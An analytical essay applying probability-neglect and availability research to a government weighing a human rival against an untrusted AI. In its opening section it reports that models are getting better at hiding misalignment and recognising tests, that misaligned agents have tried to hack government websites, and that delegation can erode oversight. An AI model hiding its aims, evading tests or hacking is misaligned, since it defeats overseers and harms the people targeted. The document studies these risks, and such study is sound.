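# Probability neglect and vividness in weighing a human rival against AI misalignment

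## The choice between a human enemy and an untrusted AI

Probability neglect is the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard for how likely it is. Vividness is how concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging something is. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied both mainly through familiar hazards such as cancer, flying and terrorism. As AI systems grow more capable, governments may have to decide whether to remove the threat from a human enemy by relying on a powerful AI system they do not trust, and the same research bears on that decision.

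Suppose a government has a hostile neighbour. Officials know the neighbour's leaders, have read its declared aims and remember its last attack. The government also has an AI system that could plausibly end the threat, for example by finding the neighbour's submarines or disabling its missiles. The engineers who built the system suspect that it may have aims of its own, but they can neither confirm this nor rule it out. If the government doesn't use the system, the neighbour stays as dangerous as before. If it does, it removes that threat but takes on the danger that the AI will pursue its own aims. That danger has no identifiable person behind it and no precedent on the scale that people fear. A faction fighting for power inside one country could face the same choice.

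### What makes an AI system untrusted

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives the party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned system would also have to get past safety measures, which might keep it under control.

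*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misalignment as one category of AI risk, alongside structural risks and misuse, in which people use AI for harmful ends. A rival's AI programme would fall under misuse, so a government weighing a human rival against misalignment may be comparing two AI risks.

Inspecting the government's system will not settle whether it is safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no training method yet reliably makes a system do what its developers want, researchers often cannot explain why a system gives a particular answer, and nobody can offer firm, measurable assurances that it will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) adds that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when someone is testing them. An untrusted AI is therefore one that people suspect, but do not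 know, is misaligned.

The research also does not supply a probability, so officials who want one have to estimate it by judgment. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial test settings. They say that it is not a probability and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. Their assessment covers systems only up to mid-2025. By the time of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, misaligned agents had already tried to hack government websites and outside companies, though a hacking attempt is still far less serious than the catastrophe in question.

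Fear of a rival can also add to the danger. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive route to loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust in the system lead people to delegate important decisions until human oversight is no longer practical. Their own assessment does not cover this route.

### Misjudging a probability and misweighting it

A decision about an uncertain danger has two steps and can go wrong at either. In Fox and Tversky's model, from *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty* (1998), a person first judges how probable an event is and then chooses much as people do when they know the odds. Barberis applies these steps to rare, high-impact events in *The Psychology of Tail Events* (2013). Someone might judge an event with a true chance of 0.001 to have a chance of 0.002, and then give it even more weight than that when choosing. The inflated estimate is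 a false belief, while the extra weight is a matter of preference, since it would remain even if the person knew the true chance. Barberis considers overestimation a mistake but is less sure that overweighting is one.

The best-known source of misjudged probabilities is the availability heuristic, judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) give the example of a person who estimates the local divorce rate by recalling divorces among acquaintances. The method often works, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency affects how easily an event comes to mind.

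There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and a war with a particular rival is close to a one-off. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people see an event as unique, they try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. They judge the event probable if a single compelling story comes to mind, and impossible or highly unlikely if no reasonable one does. This part of the paper is informed conjecture, and its ten studies, on word counts, combinations and similar topics, did not test it.

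The availability heuristic can make people overestimate a risk or underestimate it. Tversky and Kahneman remark that many people must have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film that portrayed one. Barberis uses availability to explain both why people overestimate the likelihood of dramatic accidents and why so few expected the 2008 financial crisis, since hardly anyone could recall similar economic conditions quickly turning into a crash. An official may therefore underestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if they cannot picture how software would bring down a state, or overestimate it if they have just watched a film about one.

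*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) follows the psychologists Nisbett and Ross in calling information vivid when it is emotionally interesting, concrete and close to us in time, space or the senses. A vivid account of an attack may be easier to recall, which makes an attack seem more probable. It may also be more frightening, which increases the weight people give to an attack when they decide. The paper pooled 43 experiments and found that vivid messages had small-to-medium effects on attitudes and intentions, neither of which is a judgment of probability.

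Probability neglect is a failure at the second step. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that when intense emotions are engaged, people tend to focus on the bad outcome and not on its likelihood. He distinguishes this from the availability heuristic. People who use that heuristic still try to judge how likely a harm is, by how easily they can recall examples, while people who neglect probability have largely stopped trying. Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to know which of the two is driving behaviour. He also allows that neglect can lead people to treat a real risk as though it did not exist.

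### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and estimate nothing about any actual rival or AI system. The rival has a 10% chance of inflicting a loss of 1. The AI system would remove that threat entirely, but it has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10. (A 20% chance that the system is misaligned, and a 10% chance that a misaligned system then defeats its safeguards and causes the loss, would give this figure.) The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

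- without the AI: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10
- with the AI: 0.02 × 10 = 0.20

The government should refuse the AI's help and live with the rival.

Now suppose the officials are afraid. They know the chance of an attack is 10%, but they give it a weight of 0.5 when they decide. The rival now counts for 0.50 against 0.20 for the AI, so they turn the system on. Any weight above 0.20 would reverse the decision.

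Ordinary overweighting of small chances would not produce this result. The probability weighting function, a curve showing how much weight a person gives a stated probability when choosing, typically raises very small probabilities by the largest proportion. If the officials applied the same curve to both dangers, the AI's 2% would rise proportionally more than the rival's 10%, and they would refuse even more firmly. Fear can reverse the answer only if the weight depends on which danger they are considering. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that prospect theory, the account of risky choice from which the curve comes, gives no indication that the ratio of weights would change dramatically with the nature or description of a risk.

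A second government makes a different error and reaches the same decision. Its officials are calm about the rival and weigh the 10% correctly. But they struggle to picture how the AI danger would unfold, so they judge its chance to be 0.5% when it is really 2%. They compare 0.10 for the rival with 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 for the AI, and they turn the system on. Any estimate below 1% would have led to the same decision. Advice to stay calm would not help these officials, because they reasoned soundly from a false belief and need a better estimate.

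The two errors can also occur together. The rival then counts for 0.50 and the AI for 0.05, so using the system looks ten times better than refusing it.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and nothing else changes, the expected loss from using the system is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, well below the rival's 0.10, and the government should accept the help. But its officials dread human extinction, so they give that 0.1% a weight of 0.05. The weighted loss is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.50, and they refuse. This refusal raises the country's expected loss by 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the wrong acceptance in the earlier cases. On these figures, a government has about as much reason to guard against one mistake as the other.

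Whether governments more often overrate or underrate a human rival is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect both errors. A human enemy may want people to be afraid. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, says that terrorists show a working knowledge of probability neglect and produce fear that may greatly exceed the expected harm. A misaligned system that conceals its aims would give officials nothing comparable to react to. But a government may still underrate a familiar rival. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people in a conflict think of their own plans more easily than their opponent's, and so tend to credit the opponent with too little initiative and imagination.

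### Evidence that would reveal each error

An observer who saw only the decision could not tell these governments apart. One that turns the system on may be overweighting the rival or underestimating the AI, or it may know something that makes the choice correct. Barberis describes the same problem in financial markets. Investors overpay for shares that offer a small chance of an enormous gain. This could be because they give that chance too much weight or because they overestimate it. Testing directly which explanation is right would require reliable data on what people believe, which are hard to get.

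If fear led officials to misweigh the dangers, their actions would not match their stated beliefs. In the example, they put the chance of attack at 10% and then accept a bargain that makes sense only if it is above 20%. A better test would be to tell one group of officials that the chance of attack is 10% and a comparable group that it is 1%, keeping everything else the same. If both groups are equally keen to use the AI, they are neglecting probability, because at 1% the expected loss from the rival falls to 0.01. Running the same comparison with a less vivid danger of equal size, such as a flood, would help. If officials respond to the change in odds for the flood but not for the rival, their feelings about the rival are probably influencing their choice.

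Misjudgment is harder to establish, because no one can check the officials' 0.5% against a known answer. Tversky and Kahneman accept that the "true" probability of a unique event is unknowable, but they maintain that reliance on heuristics biases people's estimates in knowable ways. Evidence of bias would be an estimate that changes when nothing relevant has changed. For example, some officials could spend ten minutes writing out, step by step, how an AI catastrophe might happen, while others with the same information did not. If the writers then gave a higher probability, ease of imagination would be affecting the estimates, but this would not show which group was nearer the truth. The exercise might have corrected a failure of imagination or made an unlikely story too easy to believe.

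The same test applies to dread of AI as to fear of the rival. In the example, the case for refusing disappears once the chance of catastrophe drops below 1%. If officials accept a revised figure of 0.1% and still think the losses would be just as bad, but refuse as firmly as before, they are giving that chance too much weight. Officials who refuse because they do not believe the figure are disputing the probability rather than overweighting it, and their doubts may be reasonable given how little assurance anyone can offer about such systems.

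### Why a strong reaction to a rival need not be a bias

A 10% chance of attack is a serious danger, and alarm is a fitting response. Sunstein notes that emotional reactions to risk usually involve thinking. A rival's long record of aggression makes an attack easy to imagine, but it is also good evidence of what the rival may do next. Availability works well as a guide in ordinary cases like this one.

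People may also care about things other than the number of deaths or the amount of damage. Sunstein agrees that they can reasonably object more to a harm that brings special suffering or falls unfairly on some groups. He doubts that such values explain most disagreements between experts and the public, and he attributes a large part of the public's greater concern about terrorism and nuclear power to probability neglect. But such values matter here, because conquest means more than physical destruction. Suppose that citizens think subjugation by the rival is two and a half times as bad as the original figure allowed. The loss is then 2.5 and the expected loss is 0.25. Using the AI, with an expected loss of 0.20, becomes the right choice without anyone having made an error. Values can also justify greater dread of AI. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, refusing to use the AI is correct for anyone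 who sincerely regards human extinction as more than a hundred times as bad as the rival's attack.

A person who holds values of this kind should still respond to the odds, which distinguishes these values from probability neglect. An official who puts the loss from subjugation at 2.5 should change her mind if the chance of attack falls to 5%, because the expected loss is then 0.125 and the AI is again the greater danger. If she would still use the system, her view of subjugation does not explain her choice.

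## Experiments on fear and insensitivity to probability

In laboratory experiments, psychologists vary the stated probability of a danger and measure how much people's choices or prices change. They often compare an outcome that arouses strong feeling (affect-rich), such as an electric shock, with one that arouses little (affect-poor), such as a small fine.

### From a mental picture to a flat response

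Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that feelings such as dread directly affect behaviour, as do judgments of how bad and how likely each outcome is, and that the feelings respond to different things from the judgments. Traditional theories of choice treat feelings as a by-product of those judgments.

On their account, people who hear about a danger form a mental picture of it, which produces more fear if it is vivid or the danger is close in time. The picture shows the outcome but not its probability. Someone who imagines winning a lottery pictures much the same thing whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, although winning $10,000 looks very different from winning $10 million. Fear therefore rises sharply when a danger goes from impossible to possible, and little as the probability increases further. When fear and judgment conflict, people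 often act on the fear.

There is good evidence that the probability of harm has little effect on fear. In several experiments, people waited through a countdown to a possible painful shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance depended on how strong a shock they expected, but not on its stated probability, unless that was zero.

There is weaker evidence that people's actions ignore probability when their fear does. Weber and Hsee asked people to price risky investments and to rate how worried they would feel while waiting for the result. Their worry hardly varied with probability, but their prices did. So people can take the odds into account when they choose, even if their feelings barely reflect them. Sunstein discusses this result and adds that the investments did not stir strong emotions in most people, and that stronger feelings might have had more influence.

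Loewenstein and colleagues tried to connect feeling with action by asking 115 students to imagine that their taxi driver was drunk and that the alternative was a five-mile walk. The students rated how worried they would be and how likely they would be to get out, then rated the average student on both. Those who rated themselves as more worried than the average student also tended to rate themselves as more likely to get out (a correlation of 0.58). The theory predicts this, but a student who simply thought the ride more dangerous would also have given both answers.

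Fear can also improve decisions. In a card game that Damasio and his collaborators devised, two of the four decks paid well but carried occasional losses large enough to make them bad bets. Healthy players showed a skin response before drawing from these decks. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed none, went back to the bad decks sooner after a loss, and often went bankrupt even though they understood the game. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients would have come out ahead if the risky decks had paid better on average.

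### The shape of the weighting curve

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that the weight people give a probability depends on how much feeling the outcome arouses. In prospect theory, a 1% chance has the same weight whatever the outcome. They predicted that the probability weighting function would rise more steeply near 0% and 100%, and be flatter in between, for outcomes that arouse strong feelings.

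A formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 makes the claim more exact:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it receives, and γ (gamma) measures sensitivity to probability. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values raise the weight of small chances and reduce the weight of large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for hypothetical losses of money. The table compares that value with 0.40, an illustrative value for a flatter curve, and with complete neglect of probability.

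| Stated chance | Weight at γ = 0.69 | Weight at γ = 0.40 | Complete neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.111 | c |
| 10% | 0.170 | 0.186 | c |
| 99% | 0.945 | 0.695 | c |

Under complete neglect, the weight is 0 when the danger is impossible and a constant c at every probability between 0 and 1. Going from a 1% chance to a 99% chance therefore leaves the weight unchanged, whereas it multiplies the weight by about 24 at γ = 0.69 and by about 6 at γ = 0.40.

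### Shocks, a trip to Europe and a kiss

In the shock study, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked some people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one with some chance of a $20 penalty. Each person saw a single probability and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median amount they would pay to avoid the penalty rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, it rose from $7 to $10.

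People paid more to avoid the shock than the penalty when the chance was small, and less when it was large. A single probability-weighting curve for both outcomes can't produce this crossover, because it would scale both prices by the same proportion.

The shock prices are closer to complete neglect of probability than to any ordinary weighting curve. In the formula, the weight at 99% divided by the weight at 1% always equals 99 to the power γ. If people's payments rise in proportion to the weights, the penalty prices imply a γ of about 0.63, which is close to the usual estimate, while the shock prices imply about 0.08. At a value that low, the formula stops making sense because it gives a 10% chance less weight than a 1% chance.

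Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern for pleasant outcomes. Some students valued a chance of $500 off their tuition, and others valued a chance of a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome. The odds made less difference to how much students valued the coupon than to how much they valued the tuition discount.

The kiss study asked people to choose between options instead of naming a price. They preferred money to a kiss when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when both were unlikely. Different probability weights can produce this reversal. If the money is worth 100 to someone and the kiss 80, and both chances receive the same weight, the money is worth more at any odds. But if the weighting parameter γ is 0.69 for the money and 0.40 for the kiss, a 1% chance is worth 4.0 for the money and 8.9 for the kiss.

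This result did not replicate. Klein and colleagues repeated the kiss study in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a project that reran published experiments across many samples and settings. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports an odds ratio of 0.87 and an effect size (d) of −0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.03. The negative sign means that the kiss was slightly less popular when it was uncertain, the opposite of the prediction. If half of people chose the kiss when it was certain, an odds ratio of 0.87 would mean that about 47% chose it when it was unlikely.

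*Many Labs 2* did not test the tuition study or the shock study, and FORRT lists no other replication of the paper. The failed replication is therefore not direct evidence about fear, but it does count against the general theory, which was supposed to cover hope as well.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran a revised version of the shock study and found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and a certain one. That agrees with the original, but they report the result in a footnote without prices or a sample size, so readers can't tell whether the study was too small to detect a real difference.

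### A gruesome cancer

A shock and a fine differ in many ways, whereas Sunstein compared two descriptions of the same danger. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000 from arsenic in drinking water. Half the students read only that it was a risk of cancer, while the other half also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Sunstein and Zeckhauser later repeated the experiment with 67 Harvard Law School students.

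| Risk and description | Chicago: mean (median) | Harvard: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000, plain | $71 ($25) | $59 ($25) |
| 1 in 100,000, plain | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000, gruesome | $133 ($100) | $211 ($200) |
| 1 in 100,000, gruesome | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant. It also nearly disappears in dollars, since the higher risk added $123 to the average payment with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one. Standard theory favours comparing percentages, because people should pay about ten times as much to avoid ten times the risk, however bad the outcome is. But students would also produce the Chicago figures if they added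 a fixed sum for the horror and remained just as attentive to risk.

The Harvard figures are harder to explain this way. The higher risk added $182 to what students would pay when the description was plain, but only $39 when it was gruesome. However, the four groups had between 13 and 20 students each, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser call even the larger Chicago sample too small for firm conclusions.

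The clearer result in both experiments is that people respond weakly to changes in small probabilities, even without a frightening description. With the plain wording, a tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment roughly threefold at Chicago and fourfold at Harvard. Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that the word "cancer" alone may cause some of this weak response.

Anger may have a similar effect to fear. Sunstein describes experiments by Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, with radon, a gas that seeps into basements and provokes little. People reacted the same way to nuclear waste whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Outrage raised their sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the actual risk. Even when people saw how the risk compared with normal levels, outrage had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold increase.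 This matters when comparing a human rival with AI misalignment because the rival gives people someone to be angry with.

### Ignoring the odds or distorting them

A person who pays almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a bad outcome as a 99% chance might be badly distorting the odds, or might be ignoring them and thinking only about the outcome. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, point out that these two problems call for opposite remedies. Drawing attention away from the chances could help people who give small chances too much weight, while making the chances more prominent, for example with a grid of icons, could help people who ignore them.

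In the first study, 40 students at the University of Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then made 13 choices between pairs of drugs that might cause these side effects, and 13 choices between lotteries in which the prices they had named replaced the side effects.

For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might have to choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia. In the matching lottery, she would choose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The second option has a lower expected loss (2.50 francs rather than 3.00) but a larger possible loss.

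The two sets of choices should have agreed, since the prices were the students' own, but students reversed their preference 46% of the time. Pachur and colleagues call this discrepancy the affect gap. They then checked which rule best predicted each student's choices. The minimax rule picks the option with the less bad worst outcome and disregards probability. With money, 60% of students best fitted expected value and 5% best fitted minimax. With side effects, 30% fitted expected value and 45% fitted minimax. In a later study with 96 students, the share who fitted minimax rose even more, from 21% with money to 76% with side effects.

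That later study also recorded what students looked at, by having them click on boxes to reveal outcomes and probabilities. In each money problem, they opened outcomes 5.58 times on average and probabilities 5.53 times. In each side-effect problem, the averages were 4.46 and 4.00. Students checked both less often for side effects, but probabilities still made up about 47% of what they opened, compared with 50% for money. People who had stopped caring about the odds would have had little reason to check them four times, so it seems more likely that many students read the probabilities and then made little use of them.

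A weighting curve can imitate complete neglect, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Pachur and colleagues used a formula with two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

As before, γ measures sensitivity to probability, while δ (delta) sets the height of the curve. Fitting this curve to the combined choices of all the students gave a γ of 0.001 for side effects in both studies, which makes the weight almost constant. A constant weight cancels out when someone compares two drugs, so the choice depends only on which side effect is worse, as it does under minimax. The curve and the minimax rule fitted the side-effect choices about equally well.

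Pachur and colleagues also studied pleasant outcomes, asking 80 students about hotel extras such as a sea view or a massage. The students reversed their preferences here too, 37% of the time, but γ was nearly the same for the extras (0.62) as for money (0.60). This result and the failed replication of the kiss study suggest that emotion flattens the probability weighting curve more reliably for unpleasant outcomes than for pleasant ones.

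Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, gave 82 students 44 choices about money and 44 about side effects, enough to fit a separate curve to each person. Prospect theory best described about 95% of students when they chose about money. When they chose about side effects with no prices shown, this fell to 29%, and another 31% fitted minimax, a rule that ignores probability. So probability neglect describes some people well, but the largest group, the remaining 40%, fitted neither model better than chance and has no good description yet.

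The fitted curves for side effects were also higher than those for money. Average γ fell from 0.49 for money to 0.34 for side effects, while average δ rose from 1.72 to 5.58. With these averages, the formula gives a 1% chance of losing money a weight of 0.15 and a 1% chance of a side effect a weight of 0.54. At 10% the weights are 0.37 and 0.73, and at 99% they are 0.94 and 0.96. Individual students varied so much that these curves may not describe any of them. But the change in height matters because Tversky and Kahneman's formula never gives a 10% chance a weight above 0.20. The frightened officials in the worked example gave it 0.5, so their curve must have been raised as well as flat.

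Suter and colleagues also tried a model that combines calculation with a feeling that ignores probability. The feeling's weight was 0.44 for side effects and 0.20 for money. The combined model predicted people's choices no better than the simpler models and failed to explain the choices of just as many people.

### Whether pricing causes the flat response

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) offered another explanation for the shock prices. They argued that people respond differently to shocks and fines because of how experimenters present them. A 1% chance is easy to combine with a $20 fine because both are numbers, but it is harder to combine with a shock, which is not a number. Someone who has to price a chance of a shock may think of a sum that seems reasonable for a shock and barely adjust it for the odds.

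One of Suter and colleagues' experiments supports this. They report that people who first decided what an item was worth in money later responded to probability as strongly for the item as for cash. But the items were consumer goods, which arouse little feeling, so the experiment does not show that the same would happen with something frightening.

Suter and colleagues tested the objection with side effects. Half of their students saw their own price next to each side effect, for example "fever (15 Sfr)", and the other half saw only the side effect. The prices made almost no difference. Average γ was 0.35 with them and 0.34 without them, and preference reversals were equally common. A lack of numbers therefore cannot be the main cause of the affect gap in these choices. The objection could still apply to the original shock prices, because Suter and colleagues studied choices between drugs,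 not prices for gambles.

They also compared less and more upsetting outcomes within each format. Among losses of money, γ was 0.42 for the less upsetting losses and 0.23 for the more upsetting ones. Among side effects, it was 0.29 and 0.22. Format can't explain these differences. But the more upsetting losses of money were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so the size of the stakes could explain the effect.

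Another way to test the objection is to remove money completely. Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave 37 people real shocks to the foot, at four levels below the strongest shock each person could bear. Participants first experienced the shocks at various odds over 120 trials, then made 60 choices between a stronger but less likely shock and a weaker but more likely one. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gave a median γ of 0.685, almost identical to their 0.69 for imaginary losses of money.

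This appears to be strong evidence for McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, since people who did not have to name a price weighed the odds of a shock in the ordinary way. It calls for caution, though, because the method built in some sensitivity to probability. To estimate γ, Berns and colleagues ranked 20 gambles using all 190 pairwise comparisons, but participants had made only 60 of them. For the other 130, the researchers assumed that people would prefer less pain and a lower chance of it.

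The choices support a similar conclusion without that assumption. Participants sometimes chose between the same two shocks twice, with both probabilities doubled the second time. A person who ignored probability would pick the weaker shock both times. On average, participants switched in about two of the six cases where a switch was possible. Some of this may have been carelessness, but the switches tended to go in the direction that ordinary probability weighting predicts.

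The lowest chance of a shock in this study was 1 in 6, and participants had felt dozens of shocks before they chose. The study is therefore good evidence that people can weigh the odds of a painful outcome they know well, but it is little evidence of how they weigh a 1% chance of something they have only imagined.

### Seeing one probability or two

In the shock and arsenic studies, each person saw one probability, a design psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the same person sees two or more options together. The distinction matters because a small probability is hard to judge alone. Most people know that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worse than one of 1 in 1,000,000, but either seems small on its own.

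People who judge each risk separately can look insensitive to probability even when they feel no fear. Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein describes, found that the average premium people would pay for insurance was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Insensitivity to probability therefore doesn't prove strong emotion. But the difficulty of judging small numbers cannot fully explain the shock study. People can see that 1% is low and 99% is high without a comparison, and those who priced the $20 penalty had no trouble telling them apart.

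Joint evaluation helps people rank risks correctly, but they still respond too weakly to differences in probability. In one study that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to reduce a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to reduce it by 4 in 100,000, although standard theory suggests they should pay about three times as much. In another, more than 40% of respondents did not change their payment when the probability changed greatly.

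The drug choices lead to the same conclusion. Students saw both probabilities on every trial, and many still based their choice on which side effect was worse. Berns and colleagues' participants also saw both probabilities, as shaded parts of two circles, and weighed them normally. They may have done better because the probabilities were shown as pictures, because they had felt the shocks, or because both options involved the same kind of pain.

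The form of a government briefing therefore matters. Officials who are told only that there is a 10% chance of attack are likely to evaluate that risk separately. Putting the estimate for an AI catastrophe beside it should at least help them notice which danger is more likely, but the drug experiments suggest that this would not be enough to make them use the odds properly.

### From side effects to war and AI catastrophe

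Participants in these experiments received a probability they had no reason to dispute. Officials rarely have one they can trust, especially for AI. Sunstein accepts that when people cannot assign a probability, they might do well to focus on the worst case. The experiments apply more directly when officials accept the figures. If an intelligence agency lowers its estimate of an attack from 10% to 1% and ministers believe it, the research gives reason to expect their alarm to fall by much less than nine-tenths.

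The experiments also give some reason to expect people to ignore small risks. Sunstein describes research on insurance in which people treated risks below a certain threshold as zero and paid far more than the expected loss to insure against risks above it. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. An AI catastrophe with an estimated chance of 0.1% might fall on either side of such a threshold, so officials could dismiss it or react almost as strongly as they would to a much larger risk.

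People also pay extra to remove a danger completely. Viscusi and Magat found that people would pay considerably more to reduce the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, even though the latter reduction prevents twice as many poisonings. This preference would favor an AI system that promised to end the threat from a rival. It would also favor leaving the system switched off, which would reduce the danger from that system to zero.

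Participants in the laboratory experiments were protecting their own bodies and money. Officials decide on behalf of millions of people, which could make them calmer. In a study by Eisenberg and colleagues, more anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves, but their anxiety did not predict their choices for a hypothetical other person. However, a leader who might die in the war or lose office because of it also has a personal stake in the decision.

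War and AI catastrophe are also vastly worse than insomnia or a 200-franc loss. The students in Suter and colleagues' study were less sensitive to probability when the losses were larger and more upsetting, which gives no support to the idea that people pay more attention to the odds when more is at stake. But even the largest losses in the study were trivial next to a war, and real decisions on that scale involve advisers and time to think.

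The comparison between two dangers is the hardest part of the government's choice to infer from these experiments. Neglecting probability does not automatically favour using the AI. Officials who ignored the odds on both sides of the worked example would compare a loss of 1 with a loss of 10 and refuse to use the AI. Neglect would draw them towards the AI only if they ignored the odds for the rival but not for the AI. Only the kiss study asked people to choose directly between an affect-rich outcome and an affect-poor one, but it concerned prizes, and its result reversed when Klein and colleagues repeated it. None of these experiments had people choose between a frightening danger and a less vivid one while the odds of each varied, which is the choice that most resembles the government's.

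## Experiments on recall, imagination and vivid detail

In most of the experiments on fear, researchers told participants the odds. Officials who have to judge the odds of an AI catastrophe themselves may rely on how easily they can recall or imagine one. Most research on this habit concerns things people have seen or read about, but a few experiments have tested what happens when a danger is hard to picture or outside people's experience, which is closer to the officials' situation.

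### Recall as a stand-in for frequency

People are good at sensing how easily examples would come to mind, which is the ability the availability heuristic depends on. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates closely tracked the numbers people actually named (correlation 0.93).

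The ease of thinking of examples can mislead people about how common something is. People can think of words that begin with K more easily than words with K as the third letter. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about K, L, N, R and V, and 105 of them judged most of these letters to be more common at the start of a word. All five are more common as the third letter. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

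Fame has a similar effect. In another study, people heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Those asked to recall the list remembered an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. An enemy whose leaders and past attacks are well known may seem more dangerous for the same reason.

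### Ease of recall or amount recalled

These studies don't show that the feeling of ease matters. People remembered more of the famous names, so they may have judged by how many they remembered. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990) separated ease from amount. It asked 40 women at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Six examples are fairly easy to produce and twelve are hard. Describing twelve assertive occasions rather than six should therefore make a woman feel more assertive if she goes by the amount she recalled, and less assertive if she goes by ease.

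The women's ratings of their own assertiveness followed how easily they recalled examples. On a ten-point scale, those who recalled six assertive occasions rated themselves 6.3 on average, against 5.2 for those who recalled twelve. For unassertive occasions, the averages were 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. This pattern just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it appeared again, more clearly, among 158 students.

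In a third experiment, 78 women did the task while listening to meditation music, and some were given a reason to think the music made the task easier or harder. Those asked for six examples were told that the music helped people recall the kind of occasion they were looking for, and those asked for twelve were told that it helped people recall the opposite kind. Among these women the pattern reversed, with average ratings of 3.9 after six assertive examples and 4.8 after twelve. This is weak evidence because the groups had only nine or ten women each, but it suggests that people discount ease of recall when they know its source. An official who realises that an attack comes to mind easily because of last night's film might also discount that ease.

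Later researchers have not always found the effect. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021), people sometimes base their judgments on the number of examples they produced, even though the experimenter chose that number. The women in the German studies were also judging their own personalities, which is quite different from judging a danger.

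### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause of death in each of several pairs killed more Americans. Other students estimated the yearly deaths from each of about 40 causes. The table gives the answers of 39 students who were told only that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The averages are geometric means, which are less distorted by a few huge guesses than arithmetic means are.

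| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. People who know little and guess somewhere in the middle would make the same errors, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of availability. But the students also misjudged particular causes relative to others that were about as common. Their estimate for homicide was about twice what the general pattern would predict from its true frequency, and their estimate for diabetes was about a third of what it would predict.

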